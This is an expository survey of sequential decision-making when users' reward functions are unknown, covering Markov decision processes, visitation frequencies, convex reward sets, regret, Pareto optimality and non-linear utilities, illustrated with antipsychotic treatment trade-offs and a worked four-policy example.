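# Planning for Users Whose Priorities Are Unknown: Convex Sets of Reward Functions in Sequential Decision-Making

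## Background: decisions made for users who are not yet known

Planning for users with unknown priorities is a problem in sequential decision-making, the study of how to choose a series of actions when each one changes the situation for the next. In the textbook version, the designer knows the goal and looks for the best way to reach it. When the users are unknown, the designer must use trial data or a simulator to produce a policy, a rule for choosing actions, before learning who will use it or how they will trade one good outcome against another.

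In medicine, for example, some drugs work very well against symptoms but have severe side effects, while others are less effective but have milder side effects. Doctors, patients and families weigh the two according to their own preferences. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012) point out in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* that analysts do not know those preferences when they analyse the trial data.

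Patients differ on this. In *Antipsychotic treatment experiences of people with bipolar I disorder*, an online survey from 2020, participants compared a hypothetical new drug with their current or most recent one. Most often they wanted a small improvement in either symptoms or a side effect, with no change in the other. But among people who had named weight gain as a side effect they most wanted to avoid, almost a third chose slightly worse control of symptoms in exchange for a large improvement in weight gain. This preference is probably less common among all patients. Wezenberg, Bouws and colleagues (2026) write in *Antipsychotic Medication Preferences* that large-scale studies of individual patients' preferences are lacking, so designers have had little data to use.

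Planners may also not know a price in advance. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, describe a public transport system whose operator wants to keep both travel times and pollution low. Economists can put a money value on each, but the price of pollution credits fluctuates constantly on the open market. Computing a new plan every day may be infeasible for a complex system, so the operator has to plan before knowing the price.

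### The decision problem

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting distribution over the states, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of moving to each possible next state from each state and action. It also has a reward function r(s, a), which assigns a number to taking action a in state s. In the clinical case, the state summarises the patient's condition, the action is a treatment, and the reward measures how well the patient is doing. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything that helps to predict the next state. A designer can always make this true by including the whole history in the state, but Lizotte and colleagues warn that this may not be feasible, because the policy has to be learnable from limited trial data.

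A policy can be deterministic, with one action for each state, or it can give probabilities for the actions. Its value is the expected sum of the rewards it collects. In a problem with no fixed end, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 keeps this sum finite. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts about 0.35 times as much as an immediate one. A clinical trial with a fixed number of stages needs no discounting, so the rewards are simply added.

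When the reward is known, a policy can be optimal without memory or randomisation. Grand-Clément (2026) proves the standard result in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that every finite discounted MDP has a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting state.

### Dynamics from data, rewards from users

Specifying an MDP requires both its dynamics and a reward function. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, observe that in many applications the dynamics are fairly stable, while reward functions reflect the goals of particular users and vary much more. Analysts can also estimate transition probabilities from observations, such as enough trial records of which treatment each patient received and what condition followed. Nobody can observe a reward function in this way, except in narrow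 settings where success has a simple and objective measure.

An MDP needs a numerical reward for every state and action, but people find it extremely difficult to express the strength of a preference as a precise number. Regan and Boutilier describe another problem, specific to sequential decisions. A user may call a state good because it leads to other good states, which confuses its immediate reward with its long-term value.

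The split between shared dynamics and personal rewards is still an assumption. Lizotte and colleagues treat a preference as a fixed feature of the user that does not affect the transitions. But a patient who greatly dislikes gaining weight may stop taking the drug, in which case the preference affects what happens next. The split is most plausible when the recorded state already includes factors such as adherence to treatment.

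### Visitation frequencies

The value of a policy is an awkward function of its action probabilities. The chance of reaching a state at the third step depends on the actions at the first and second, so the value contains products of probabilities from different states, and Grand-Clément notes that it is in general not concave. A change of variables removes the difficulty. The visitation frequency of a state and action is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes that action in that state:

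f(s, a) = Σₜ γ^t · Pr(the state is s and the action is a at step t)

To get the value, take the expected reward at each step, which is the sum over all states and actions of their probability at that step times r(s, a). Discount it, add up the steps, and then collect the terms that belong to the same state and action. The result is

value = Σ r(s, a) · f(s, a) = r · f

where the sum runs over all states and actions. In words, the value is the dot product of the reward and the visitation frequencies.

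A small example adapted from Grand-Clément illustrates the calculation. A process starts in a home state, where one action leads to a "good" state and the other to a "bad" state. From either one it returns home and repeats. With γ = 0.9, the home state has a total frequency of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26. The other two states share a total of 4.74, in proportions that depend on the policy. Suppose one user gets a reward of 1 in the good state and 0 elsewhere. A policy that always heads for the good state then has a value of 4.74. For a second user, who gets the reward of 1 in the bad state instead, the same policy has a value of 0. The frequencies are the same for both users, so evaluating the policy for the second user takes one new dot product and no new simulation.

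Not every table of non-negative numbers is a possible table of frequencies. The discounted time spent in a state must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow into it from all states:

Σₐ f(s′, a) = start(s′) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · f(s, a)

where the sum on the right runs over all s and a. Conversely, any non-negative table that meets these conditions belongs to some policy. To recover the policy, divide f(s, a) by the total frequency of state s, which gives the probability of action a in that state. (In a state with zero frequency, any action will do.) Because the conditions are linear, the possible tables form a polytope, a region with flat faces and finitely many corners, and the corners are the frequencies of deterministic policies. Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, derive the same kind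 of identity for problems with a fixed number of stages. There the frequencies carry a time index and are ordinary probabilities.

The value of a fixed policy is therefore linear in the reward, which is important when users are unknown. If one user's reward is 30% of r₀ plus 70% of r₁, then any policy's value to that user is 30% of its value under r₀ plus 70% of its value under r₁. This linearity requires the transition probabilities to stay the same. They appear in the flow conditions, so changing them changes the polytope, and Grand-Clément does not use visitation frequencies when the transitions are uncertain.

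### Return vectors

Trial records usually contain several measures of well-being, and each can serve as a reward in its own right. These separate objectives are the basis rewards. Lizotte and colleagues build a user's reward as a weighted average of them, with priority weights that are non-negative and sum to one. With two basis rewards a single number w is enough:

r = (1 − w) · r₀ + w · r₁

A user with w = 0 cares only about the first objective, and a user with w = 1 only about the second. By linearity, a designer can calculate a policy's value for every w from its expected total on each basis reward. These totals form the policy's return vector, which has one number per objective and replaces a table with an entry for every state and action.

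This form rules out some users. There may be no w that describes someone who would give up much of the total to get at least moderate success on both objectives. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who prefers a site with some of each of two minerals, to satisfy different clients, although for any fixed prices some other site is worth more.

Designers can also combine policies. The simplest way is to draw one policy at random at the start and keep to it throughout. If the draw picks policy 1 with probability p and policy 2 otherwise, the expected return vector is p times policy 1's vector plus (1 − p) times policy 2's. Every point on the line between two achievable return vectors is therefore achievable, which means the achievable region is convex. Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, show that for a broad class of objectives that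 includes discounted sums, a mixture of at most d + 1 non-random policies reproduces any achievable vector of d expected returns.

In their example, a commuter can cycle or wait for a train during a strike, and wants to be on time with a probability above 90% and to travel for less than 27 time units on average. No deterministic policy meets both conditions, but choosing at random between always waiting for the train and trying the train twice before cycling does.

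The same result also follows from the frequencies. A return vector is a linear function of f, and a linear function maps a polytope to a polytope, so in a finite discounted MDP the achievable region has flat sides and finitely many corners. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) uses this argument for long-run average costs. The paper also shows that a policy can randomise its choice of action in each state, at each step, instead of randomising once at the start. Averaging the frequencies of two policies equally is generally not the same as choosing between their actions with equal probability in each state, because one policy may visit a state far more often than the other.

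Convexity in this sense concerns averages. Each patient receives one course of treatment, not a mixture, and Roijers and colleagues remark that choosing a patient's treatment by coin flip may be inappropriate. If the designer is not allowed to randomise, the points between the vectors that non-random policies achieve are not generally available.

### Four policies

Lizotte and colleagues illustrate their method with four points that stand for four actions at a single final decision. If we treat these points as the return vectors of four complete policies, we get an example small enough to check by hand. Here the first number measures symptom relief and the second measures avoided weight gain, and higher is better for both. A policy's value to a user with weight w is (1 − w) times the first number plus w times the second.

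| Policy | Return vector | Value at w = 0 | Value at w = 0.5 | Value at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| C | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| D | (0.2, 0.7) | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Suppose the designer trains for symptom relief alone (w = 0). The best policy is A, with a value of 0.8. If the user cares only about avoiding weight gain (w = 1), A is worth 0.2 to them, while D would have been worth 0.7. They lose 0.5, more than two thirds of what was possible. If the designer instead trains for w = 1, the best policy is D, which gives a user with w = 0 a value of 0.2 when A would have given 0.8. In both cases the designer found the best policy for the chosen w, but the user had a different w.

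Randomising between the two specialists, A and D, works poorly. An even draw between them has the return vector (0.5, 0.45), which matches B on symptom relief but is worse on weight gain. An even draw between A and B gives (0.65, 0.4), and none of the four policies is at least as good on both objectives. C is no use to any of these users because B beats it on both objectives.

### What the designer can deliver

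The designer can give every user the same policy. Some settings require this, for instance when a device has room for only one fixed rule or when an institution must treat all its clients alike. The designer then needs a standard for judging a policy across users who disagree about it.

If the user can choose at the time of use, the designer can deliver several policies with their return vectors, for example A, B and D. The transport operator would look up the day's price and pick the policy with the highest weighted value. A patient might have no weight to state but could compare the options, which Roijers and colleagues consider easier than weighing hypothetical trade-offs in advance. The designer can also deliver a single policy that takes the priorities as an input alongside the state. Lizotte and colleagues write their policy this way, so that a doctor can see which treatment it recommends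 for each preference and whether a small change in preference would alter the recommendation.

The designer can also deliver a model of the dynamics and leave the planning until a user's reward is known. This works for any reward that depends on the model's states and actions, including ones outside the original list of objectives. However, each new reward requires its own planning run, which the transport operator wanted to avoid.

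## A family of decision problems that differ only in their reward

Whichever of these the designer delivers, the starting point is the same. The designer knows the states S, the actions A, the transition probabilities P, the discount factor γ and the starting distribution, but not the reward function r. Instead of one MDP there is a family of them:

{(S, A, P, γ, r) : r in R}

The reward set R contains every reward function that a future user might have. Each r in R gives one ordinary MDP. These MDPs all have the same dynamics, so they have the same polytope of visitation frequencies. In a problem with a fixed number of stages, that number replaces γ.

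A reward function has one number for each state-action pair, so we can treat it as a point in space. With 10 states and 5 actions, the space has 50 dimensions. The set R is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its members r and r′, which consists of the points λr + (1 − λ)r′ for λ between 0 and 1.

R does not specify how common each kind of user is. It depends on the units of measurement. Grand-Clément notes that multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, does not change which policies are optimal. If the designer switches from kilograms to pounds, the basis reward for avoided weight gain becomes 2.2 times as large. If R allows every weight from 0 to 1, the set of policies that are best for some user stays the same, but the worst-case value can change because it compares values between users.

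### The priority as part of the state

Lizotte and colleagues note that the family can also be viewed as a single larger problem in which the user's priority weight w is part of the state. The weight never changes and does not affect the transitions, so action a leads from (s, w) to (s′, w) with probability P(s′ | s, a). The larger problem therefore splits into separate copies of the original, one for each w.

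In a problem with stages, the value of taking action a at stage t and acting optimally afterwards is

Q_t(s, a, w) = r_t(s, a, w) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q_{t+1}(s′, a′, w)

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and the maximum over the next actions a′. The same w appears on both sides, which means that the user judges later outcomes by the same priorities as the present one. Because w can be any number between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many copies even if S is small, and the designer cannot simply solve them one at a time.

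Lizotte and colleagues assume that the doctor and patient know w when they use the policy. They also mention that w could instead be a belief about a hidden state. A weight of 0.3 would then mean a 30% chance that the patient cares only about weight gain and a 70% chance that they care only about symptoms. Both interpretations give the same expected values, as long as nothing later reveals which outcome the patient cares about. Lizotte and colleagues prefer to assume that each patient has a true w, which is also a more natural way to describe someone who cares about both outcomes.

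### Ways to write the reward set

The designer can write R in several ways, depending on what they know. If they know which outcomes matter to users but not how much, they can use all weighted averages of the basis rewards:

R = {Σᵢ wᵢ · rᵢ : wᵢ ≥ 0, Σᵢ wᵢ = 1}

In Lizotte and colleagues' schizophrenia example, the basis rewards measure symptom reduction, weight gain and quality of life. R is then a triangle with one basis reward at each corner, however many states there are, because two weights determine the third. The designer can also restrict the weights. With two objectives, if clinicians are confident that every patient's w lies between 0.2 and 0.6, R shrinks to the part of the line between those values.

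Sometimes the designer has no list of objectives, but an expert can give a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each individual reward. The set is then a box:

R = {r : l(s, a) ≤ r(s, a) ≤ u(s, a) for every s and a}

The bounds can also come from users. Regan and Boutilier ask yes-or-no questions of the form "is r(s, a) at least b?", and each answer raises a lower bound or lowers an upper one. Suppose x is the reward for a month of stable symptoms with severe weight gain, and y is the reward for a month of stable symptoms with mild weight gain. If both lie between 0 and 1, the box is a square. It includes the point x = 1, y = 0, which represents a user who prefers severe weight gain to mild, because a box cannot constrain how two rewards relate to each other.

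A polytope can. Regan and Boutilier write it as

R = {r : Cr ≤ d}

where each row of the matrix C, with the matching entry of d, is one linear inequality. If the expert also believes that mild weight gain is better than severe by at least 0.3, the designer adds the row x − y ≤ −0.3. This cuts the square down to a triangle with about a quarter of its area, and the implausible user is no longer in R. A box is a special case of a polytope, with two inequalities for each state and action. Regan and Boutilier assume that the polytope is bounded, so no reward can grow without limit.

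Another designer may already have a reward function r̂ that is roughly right. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, consider policies trained in a simulator and assume that the objective in actual use differs from the estimate by no more than a known tolerance. For rewards, this gives a ball of radius α:

R = {r : ‖r − r̂‖ₚ ≤ α}

The number p determines how to measure distance. With p = 2, it is the ordinary straight-line distance. If r̂ has x = 0.3 and y = 0.7, and α is 0.1, either reward can move by 0.1 on its own, or both can move by about 0.07. With p = ∞, both can move by the full 0.1, so the ball is a box. A ball is better suited to small errors around one reward function than to patients who disagree. A ball that includes both a patient who cares only about symptoms and one who cares only about weight gain has to be large, so it also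 includes many reward functions that nobody has.

Finally, the designer can keep every reward that is consistent with what users do or say. If a user's behaviour has visitation frequencies f and the designer assumes that it is optimal for that user, then

R = {r : r · f ≥ r · g for the frequencies g of every other policy}

A stated preference between two policies gives one inequality of the same kind. In the four-policy example, a patient who prefers B to A must have 0.5 + 0.1w ≥ 0.8 − 0.6w, or w of at least 3/7 (about 0.43). These inequalities are linear in r, so the set of rewards that satisfy them is convex. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all because it makes every policy equally good, so the designer also needs other constraints. The behaviour must also reflect the user's own choices. Lizotte and colleagues point out that their trial data often come from treatments assigned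 at random, which are not evidence of what patients want.

### Corners and inequalities

*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) sets out two standard descriptions of a polytope. The first lists its corners, and the polytope consists of all their weighted averages. The second lists the linear inequalities that its points satisfy. One list can be vastly longer than the other.

At each corner of a box, every reward equals either its lower or its upper bound. These choices are independent, so each additional state-action pair doubles the number of corners but adds only two inequalities. The table gives the counts for a problem with 10 states and 5 actions, which has 50 rewards.

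| Reward set | Inequalities | Corners |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted averages of three basis rewards | 3 (on the weights) | 3 |
| Box | 100 | 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵ |
| Ball with p = 1 | 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵ | 100 |
| Ball with p = 2 | No finite list | No finite list |

The ball with p = 1 has few corners and many inequalities, the reverse of the box. At each corner, a single reward changes by α and the rest stay the same. The inequalities are numerous because there is one for every combination of plus and minus signs, but the designer can avoid listing them all by adding a variable for the size of each change. The ball with p = 2 is round, so it is convex but not a polytope.

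Checking whether a reward belongs to R is easier with inequalities, because the designer only has to substitute the reward into each one. With corners, the designer has to search for weights that reproduce it. New information is also easier to add to a list of inequalities. In the weight-gain example, the expert's statement adds one inequality, but a list of corners would lose three of the square's four corners and gain two new ones, at (0, 0.3) and (0.7, 1).

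For a given policy, value is linear in the reward, so its lowest value over a polytope occurs at a corner. The designer can check every corner with three basis rewards, but this is impractical as a general method for a box of 50 rewards. A linear program, a standard optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, can work from the inequalities directly. Regan and Boutilier face the same difficulty when they calculate regret. Only the corners matter there too, but there are too many to list, so their algorithm generates constraints as needed.

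### When the transitions are uncertain

In a robust MDP, as the term is most often used, the transition probabilities are uncertain, which is a different and usually harder problem than uncertainty about the reward. Suppose a patient starts out well, gets a reward of 1 for each step spent well, and stays well with probability p from one step to the next. After a relapse, the reward is always 0. With γ = 0.9, the value is 1/(1 − 0.9p), which is 1 when p = 0 and 10 when p = 1. The average of these two values is 5.5, but averaging the two models gives p = 0.5 and a value of about 1.8. So value is not linear in the transition probabilities, although it is linear in the reward.

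*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites the result that finding the policy with the best worst-case value is NP-hard for general sets of transition probabilities, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Researchers usually make the problem manageable by assuming rectangularity, which means that the uncertain quantities in one state can vary independently of those in another. Grand-Clément shows that uncertain rewards do not need this assumption. This is useful here because a user's priorities link the rewards in different states, as when someone dislikes weight gain in every state.

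The family also excludes users whose preferences change the dynamics, such as the patients mentioned earlier who stop taking a drug. These patients differ from others in both r and P, so the designer needs a set of pairs (r, P). Grand-Clément proves that for such sets, even deciding whether a given policy's worst-case value falls below some level can be NP-hard. His proof uses rewards that depend on the next state. Most papers on this joint problem assume that rewards do not depend on the next state, which he stresses is a real restriction.

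### When the reward can change at every step

Each user in the family has one reward function, which stays the same throughout. This is easy to miss because researchers often describe the worst case as the choice of an imaginary adversary. In McMahan, Gordon and Blum's *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, the adversary chooses the costs after the planner has fixed a policy. The running example is a robot planning a path while an opponent places sensors to watch it. The opponent makes one choice, just as a user has one reward function.

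An adversary who could choose a new w at every step would be much more powerful. Suppose a policy earns (1, 0) on the two objectives at the first step and (0, 1) at the second, without discounting. Its value is (1 − w) + w = 1 for every user. But if w could be 1 at the first step and 0 at the second, the value would be 0, which no single user would experience. Regan and Boutilier therefore reject calculating regret stage by stage and require one consistent reward across time.

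When R is a box, the worst-case value is the same whether the reward function stays fixed or changes over time. R contains the reward function with every entry at its lower bound, and no sequence of changing rewards can give a lower value.

Because the reward function stays the same over time, a policy that observes early rewards can also use them to predict later ones. In an example from Grand-Clément, there is one state and two actions, and each user gets a reward of 1 from one action and 0 from the other. With γ = 0.9, choosing at random at every step has an expected value of 5 for either type of user. A policy that sees the rewards can try an action at random once and then keep to whichever action gives the reward of 1, for an expected value of 9.5. If the reward function could switch at every step, the first observation might be worthless. The worst-case advantage also disappears if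 R is convex, because R then includes a user who gets 0.5 from both actions, and no policy can give that user more than 5.

A patient's priorities may change during a long treatment. Lizotte and colleagues mention work by Natarajan and Tadepalli in which the weights change over time but are known at each point. In the family defined here, a patient who changes their mind is treated as a new user who starts from the current state.

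### When there is a vector of rewards but no set of weights

A multi-objective MDP has a vector of rewards instead of a single number. The vector alone does not define a reward set, because it does not specify how users combine the objectives. A designer can still rule out a policy if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The remaining policies are called Pareto optimal. In the four-policy example, the designer can rule out C because of B, but cannot choose between A, B and D from the vectors alone.

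A set of weights adds information. If a patient would choose B over all the others, w must lie between 3/7 and 3/4. A and D are still Pareto optimal, but B is better than both for any w strictly inside that range. But a set of weights excludes users like the mine owner described earlier. Researchers have used non-linear preferences for single decisions, but Lizotte and colleagues expect them to be much harder to compute with and interpret in sequential problems.

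When R includes every possible weight, the two approaches nearly coincide. Grand-Clément proves that if all objectives share the same transitions and randomised policies are allowed, every Pareto optimal policy is optimal for some set of strictly positive weights. The converse can fail when a weight is zero. A user with w = 0 is indifferent between two policies with equal symptom relief, even if one causes more weight gain.

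### The names of the family

Researchers have studied this family under several names, which tend to go with different forms of R. In 2009, Regan and Boutilier wrote about MDPs with imprecise rewards and called R the feasible reward set. They wanted to ask users as few questions as possible, so they used boxes and polytopes that shrink with each answer. Their later paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, uses "reward-uncertain" in the title and "imprecise-reward" in the text for the same model. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) kept the newer term, "reward-uncertain". The word "imprecise" alone is ambiguous, because *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters* (2017) uses it for transition probabilities, in problems that also have several objectives.

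Researchers in multi-objective decision-making arrived at this family of problems by starting with vectors of rewards. Lizotte and colleagues trace one line of this work to Barrett and Narayanan, who in 2008 computed the optimal policies for a whole class of reward functions in small problems with known dynamics. Lizotte and colleagues extended the approach to patient data with continuous measurements.

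The term "reward-robust" is now common in reinforcement learning, where a system learns its policy from experience or data, and it usually refers to maximising the worst-case value. *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (2023) uses balls as reward sets. Liu and colleagues define the problem for any reward set that is non-empty, convex and compact. A compact set is bounded and includes its boundary, so a worst reward exists. They also extend the problem to objectives that are not linear in the visitation frequencies, such as exploring as many states as possible.

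Grand-Clément's 2026 monograph brings these lines of work together. It is mainly about uncertain transitions, and it treats uncertain rewards as a related model with "much more favorable properties". It also links the reward-robust and multi-objective versions. A weighted average is never lower than the smallest number in it, so a policy's lowest value over all possible weights is the lowest of its values on the basis rewards.

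## Why the set is made convex, and when that is wrong

The reward sets described above are all convex, so a set that contains two users' reward functions also contains every weighted average of them. One reason to make the sets convex is a mathematical fact about policies that treat every user alike. The other reasons depend on what users want and what the designer has measured, so they may not hold.

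### Users in between

If one patient has w = 0.2 and another has w = 0.6, a designer would need a good reason to rule out a patient with w = 0.4. Including everyone in between also keeps the set of preferences from depending on how each reward function is scaled. Doubling one user's reward function leaves that user's preferences unchanged, but it changes which preferences the midpoint between two users' reward functions represents. The whole line segment between them still represents the same set of preferences.

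The objection to a convex set is that users may fall into separate groups. Suppose some of a clinic's patients accept any weight gain if their symptoms improve (w = 0), while the others care only about their weight (w = 1). A convex set also includes a patient with w = 0.5, whom the clinic will never see. The survey of people with bipolar disorder described earlier found that they disagree about this trade-off, but it did not establish whether there is a gap between groups. How much it matters to include users who don't exist depends on what the designer delivers.

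### One policy for everyone

Suppose every user gets the same policy, with visitation frequencies f. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards of two users, and let r = λr₁ + (1 − λ)r₂ be the reward of a user in between. Because value is linear in the reward,

r · f = λ(r₁ · f) + (1 − λ)(r₂ · f)

For any fixed policy, a user whose reward function is a weighted average of two other users' reward functions gets the same weighted average of their values, which is never lower than the smaller of the two. The lowest value over the convex set is therefore the lowest value over the original users.

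For regret, the designer also needs the best value that each user could have had. Write V*(r) for the highest value of r · g over the frequencies g of all policies. The user in between has to get both parts of the reward from one policy, whereas V*(r₁) and V*(r₂) may come from two different policies. This gives

V*(r) ≤ λV*(r₁) + (1 − λ)V*(r₂)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

regret(r) ≤ λ · regret(r₁) + (1 − λ) · regret(r₂)

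So regret is convex in the reward, and it is also worst at an extreme point, a member of the set that is not an average of other members. In the four-policy example, B has a regret of 0.3 at w = 0 and 0.1 at w = 1. Its regret at w = 0.5 is 0, below the average of 0.2, because B is the best policy there.

This answers the objection about separate groups when there is one fixed policy. Filling the gap between the groups changes neither the worst-case value nor the largest regret of any policy, so the designer makes the same choice with or without the imaginary patients. An imaginary patient can also represent the average of the real ones. If half the patients have w = 0 and half have w = 1, a policy's average value across them is its value at w = 0.5. B has the highest average, 0.55, although it is not the best policy for either group.

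The proof requires f to be the same for every user, so it does not cover policies that adapt to the rewards they observe, like the one in Grand-Clément's example.

### Different policies for different users

Averaging also matters when each user can have a different policy. If all patients have w = 0 or w = 1, the designer needs only A and D. But patients with w between about 0.43 and 0.75 are better off with B. If the designer leaves B out, the patient with w = 6/11 (about 0.55) loses most, getting 0.47 from either A or D instead of 0.55 from B.

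The designer can therefore make two mistakes. One is to assume only two groups when there are patients in between, some of whom then lose up to 0.08, or about 15% of what they could have had. The other is to assume patients in between when there are only two groups, which means computing B unnecessarily and giving the doctor a longer menu. The second mistake is much less serious in this example, but with many objectives the designer may have to compute a large number of policies that nobody will use.

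### A user who wants balance

A convex set built from basis rewards also leaves out users like the mine owner described earlier, whose priorities are not a weighted sum of the objectives. Another example is a patient who wants the smaller of the two returns to be as high as possible, because a good result on either symptom relief or weight gain does not make up for a bad result on the other. Of the four policies, this patient would choose B, whose smaller return is 0.5.

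A designer who can randomise can do better by mixing A and B. Drawing A with probability p and B otherwise gives the expected return vector (0.5 + 0.3p, 0.6 − 0.4p). Its two entries are equal when p = 1/7, and both are then 0.543.

No weight singles out the mixture, although the mixture is optimal at w = 3/7, where its value is 0.543. Its optimality there follows from the link between weights and Pareto optimal policies described earlier, which *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) also establishes for random policies. But A, B and all their mixtures have the same value at this weight, so an algorithm that maximises the weighted sum may return A, which gives this patient only 0.2. With a slightly lower w it must return A, and with a slightly higher one it must return B. To choose the mixture, the designer also needs to know that the patient wants balance.

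Without randomisation, weighted sums can miss some Pareto-optimal policies. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé tested this in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard problem in which a submarine looks for one of ten treasures. The objectives are to keep the trip short and to find a valuable treasure, and the more distant treasures are worth more. The shortest route to each treasure is Pareto optimal, but the return vectors form a curve that bends inwards. The middle treasures therefore lie below the straight line between the nearest and the farthest, and no set of weights makes any of them the best choice.

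Their alternative, Chebyshev scalarisation, uses a reference point slightly better than anything found so far. It picks the action whose largest weighted shortfall from that point is smallest. They scored each method by the area that its policies' returns cover, measured from a fixed point. Over 50 trials, the Chebyshev method averaged 938 and weighted sums averaged 762. This advantage depends on ruling out lotteries. If the operator can choose at random between the nearest and the farthest treasure, then for each middle treasure there is a lottery that does better on average on both objectives.

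### Average results and individual results

Such a lottery is useful only if the user cares about averages. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of applying a utility function, which turns a return vector into a single number. The first averages the returns and then applies the function, which gives the utility of expected returns. This suits a company that edits many videos every day and cares about average power use and delay. The second applies the function to each outcome and then averages the results, which gives the expected utility of outcomes. This suits a patient who undergoes treatment once.

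The order of averaging and applying the utility function matters for the patient who wants balance, though not for a weighted sum. Suppose each policy always produces exactly its return vector. The mixture of A and B has expected returns of 0.543 on both objectives, so the utility of its expected returns is 0.543. But one patient in seven gets A, with a smaller return of 0.2, and the others get B, with 0.5. The expected utility is therefore about 0.46, lower than the 0.5 from giving everyone B. A hospital that reports average results might prefer the mixture, while each of its patients would prefer B. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) makes the general point that users with identical non-linear utilities can prefer different policies under the two criteria. Its example of non-linear utility is users who need a minimum level on every objective.

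A designer can still represent some of these users with reward functions by adding the running total on each objective to the state. The user's utility then becomes an ordinary reward that arrives at the end of treatment. Different utility functions become different reward functions on the larger state space, and the designer can average them as before. The drawback is that the problem now has many more states.

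*Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (Gilbert, Weng and Xu, 2016) uses this idea for users who care about a quantile, such as the level of service that 99% of customers get or exceed. The quantile of a mixture of policies need not be the average of their quantiles. If one policy always gives 0.5 and another gives 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, their medians are 0.5 and 0, but an even draw between them has a median of 0.5, not 0.25. The paper's algorithm sets a target, finds the policy with the best chance of reaching it, and then raises or lowers the target. The resulting policy depends on the total so far as well as on the state. The user has to commit to the policy in advance, because it may recommend a later action that would not be optimal for someone starting from that point.

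Other non-linear effects occur within a single step. Mertens and colleagues cite car crashes, where the risk of injury rises faster than the force of impact, and many light bumps do not add up to one heavy collision. Here the designer can add the injury risk at each step as an objective with its own weight. In general, though, this does not work for utilities that apply to totals or averages. Mertens and colleagues also describe workers exposed to toxic substances, who face harm from a single high dose, from a month's total and from years of low exposure. They argue that existing methods each handle one timescale, while a responsible employer has to consider all three.

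Non-linear utility also undermines the earlier proof about the worst case. Liu and colleagues let users differ in a parameter of a general cost function, and first study costs that are strongly concave in that parameter. Such a cost can peak inside the set, so checking only the extreme points can miss the worst-off user. They also consider cases where the features that describe states and actions change between training and use. The cost may then not be concave, and the usual method, which alternates between improving the policy and finding a worse case for it, can cycle without converging.

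### Preferences that no reward function expresses

Sometimes no reward function on the same states and actions fits a user, whether or not it is a weighted sum of the basis rewards. Suppose the patient who wants balance judges a policy by the smaller of its two expected returns. This patient is indifferent between A and D, since the smaller return is 0.2 in both, but strictly prefers an even draw between them, which has expected returns of 0.5 and 0.45. Any reward function that gives A and D the same value gives their mixture that value too.

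*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies which tasks Markov rewards, which do not depend on the history, can express. It considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. It proves that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

One of their examples has two states with two actions each, and every combination of actions is acceptable except one. A clinical version is a drug that a patient may take in the first phase of treatment or in the second, but not in both. Suppose the drug does not affect the patient's recorded condition, and the state in the second phase does not include the earlier treatment. If taking the drug only in the first phase is as good as never taking it, the reward in that phase must be the same with or without the drug. The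 same holds for the second phase. Taking it in both phases is then just as good as never taking it, even though the patient wanted to rule that out.

The designer can avoid this problem by recording the first treatment in the state and penalising the second dose, or by letting the acceptable policies differ in value. With the second approach, a penalty of 0.1 per dose gives the three acceptable policies values of 0, −0.1 and −0.1, and the fourth policy −0.2. Abel and colleagues also provide polynomial-time algorithms that either find a suitable reward function or establish that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a ranking of policies to have a Markov reward.

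Some impossibility results don't describe a plausible user. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, in which the task is to prefer one of two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. The policies behave identically, so a patient would have no reason to prefer one over the other. The desire for balance and the limit of one dose are more serious because patients could have either.

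### Moderate treatments and changing preferences

The most direct challenge to the weighted-sum model in the clinical example is *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support* (Lizotte and Laber, 2016), which drops the assumptions that preferences are linear and that they stay the same during treatment. Lizotte had helped develop the weighted-sum model.

Lizotte and Laber illustrate the first problem with two extreme treatments, whose expected rewards are (1, 9) and (9, 1), and a moderate one with (4.9, 4.9). With equal weights, each extreme treatment is worth 5 and the moderate one 4.9. With any other weights, one of the extremes is worth more than 5. A method based on weighted sums therefore never recommends the moderate treatment, even though many patients might choose it. Lizotte and Laber would show the doctor all three. Choosing between the extremes by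 coin flip gives (5, 5) on average, but this doesn't help a patient, who gets only one of them.

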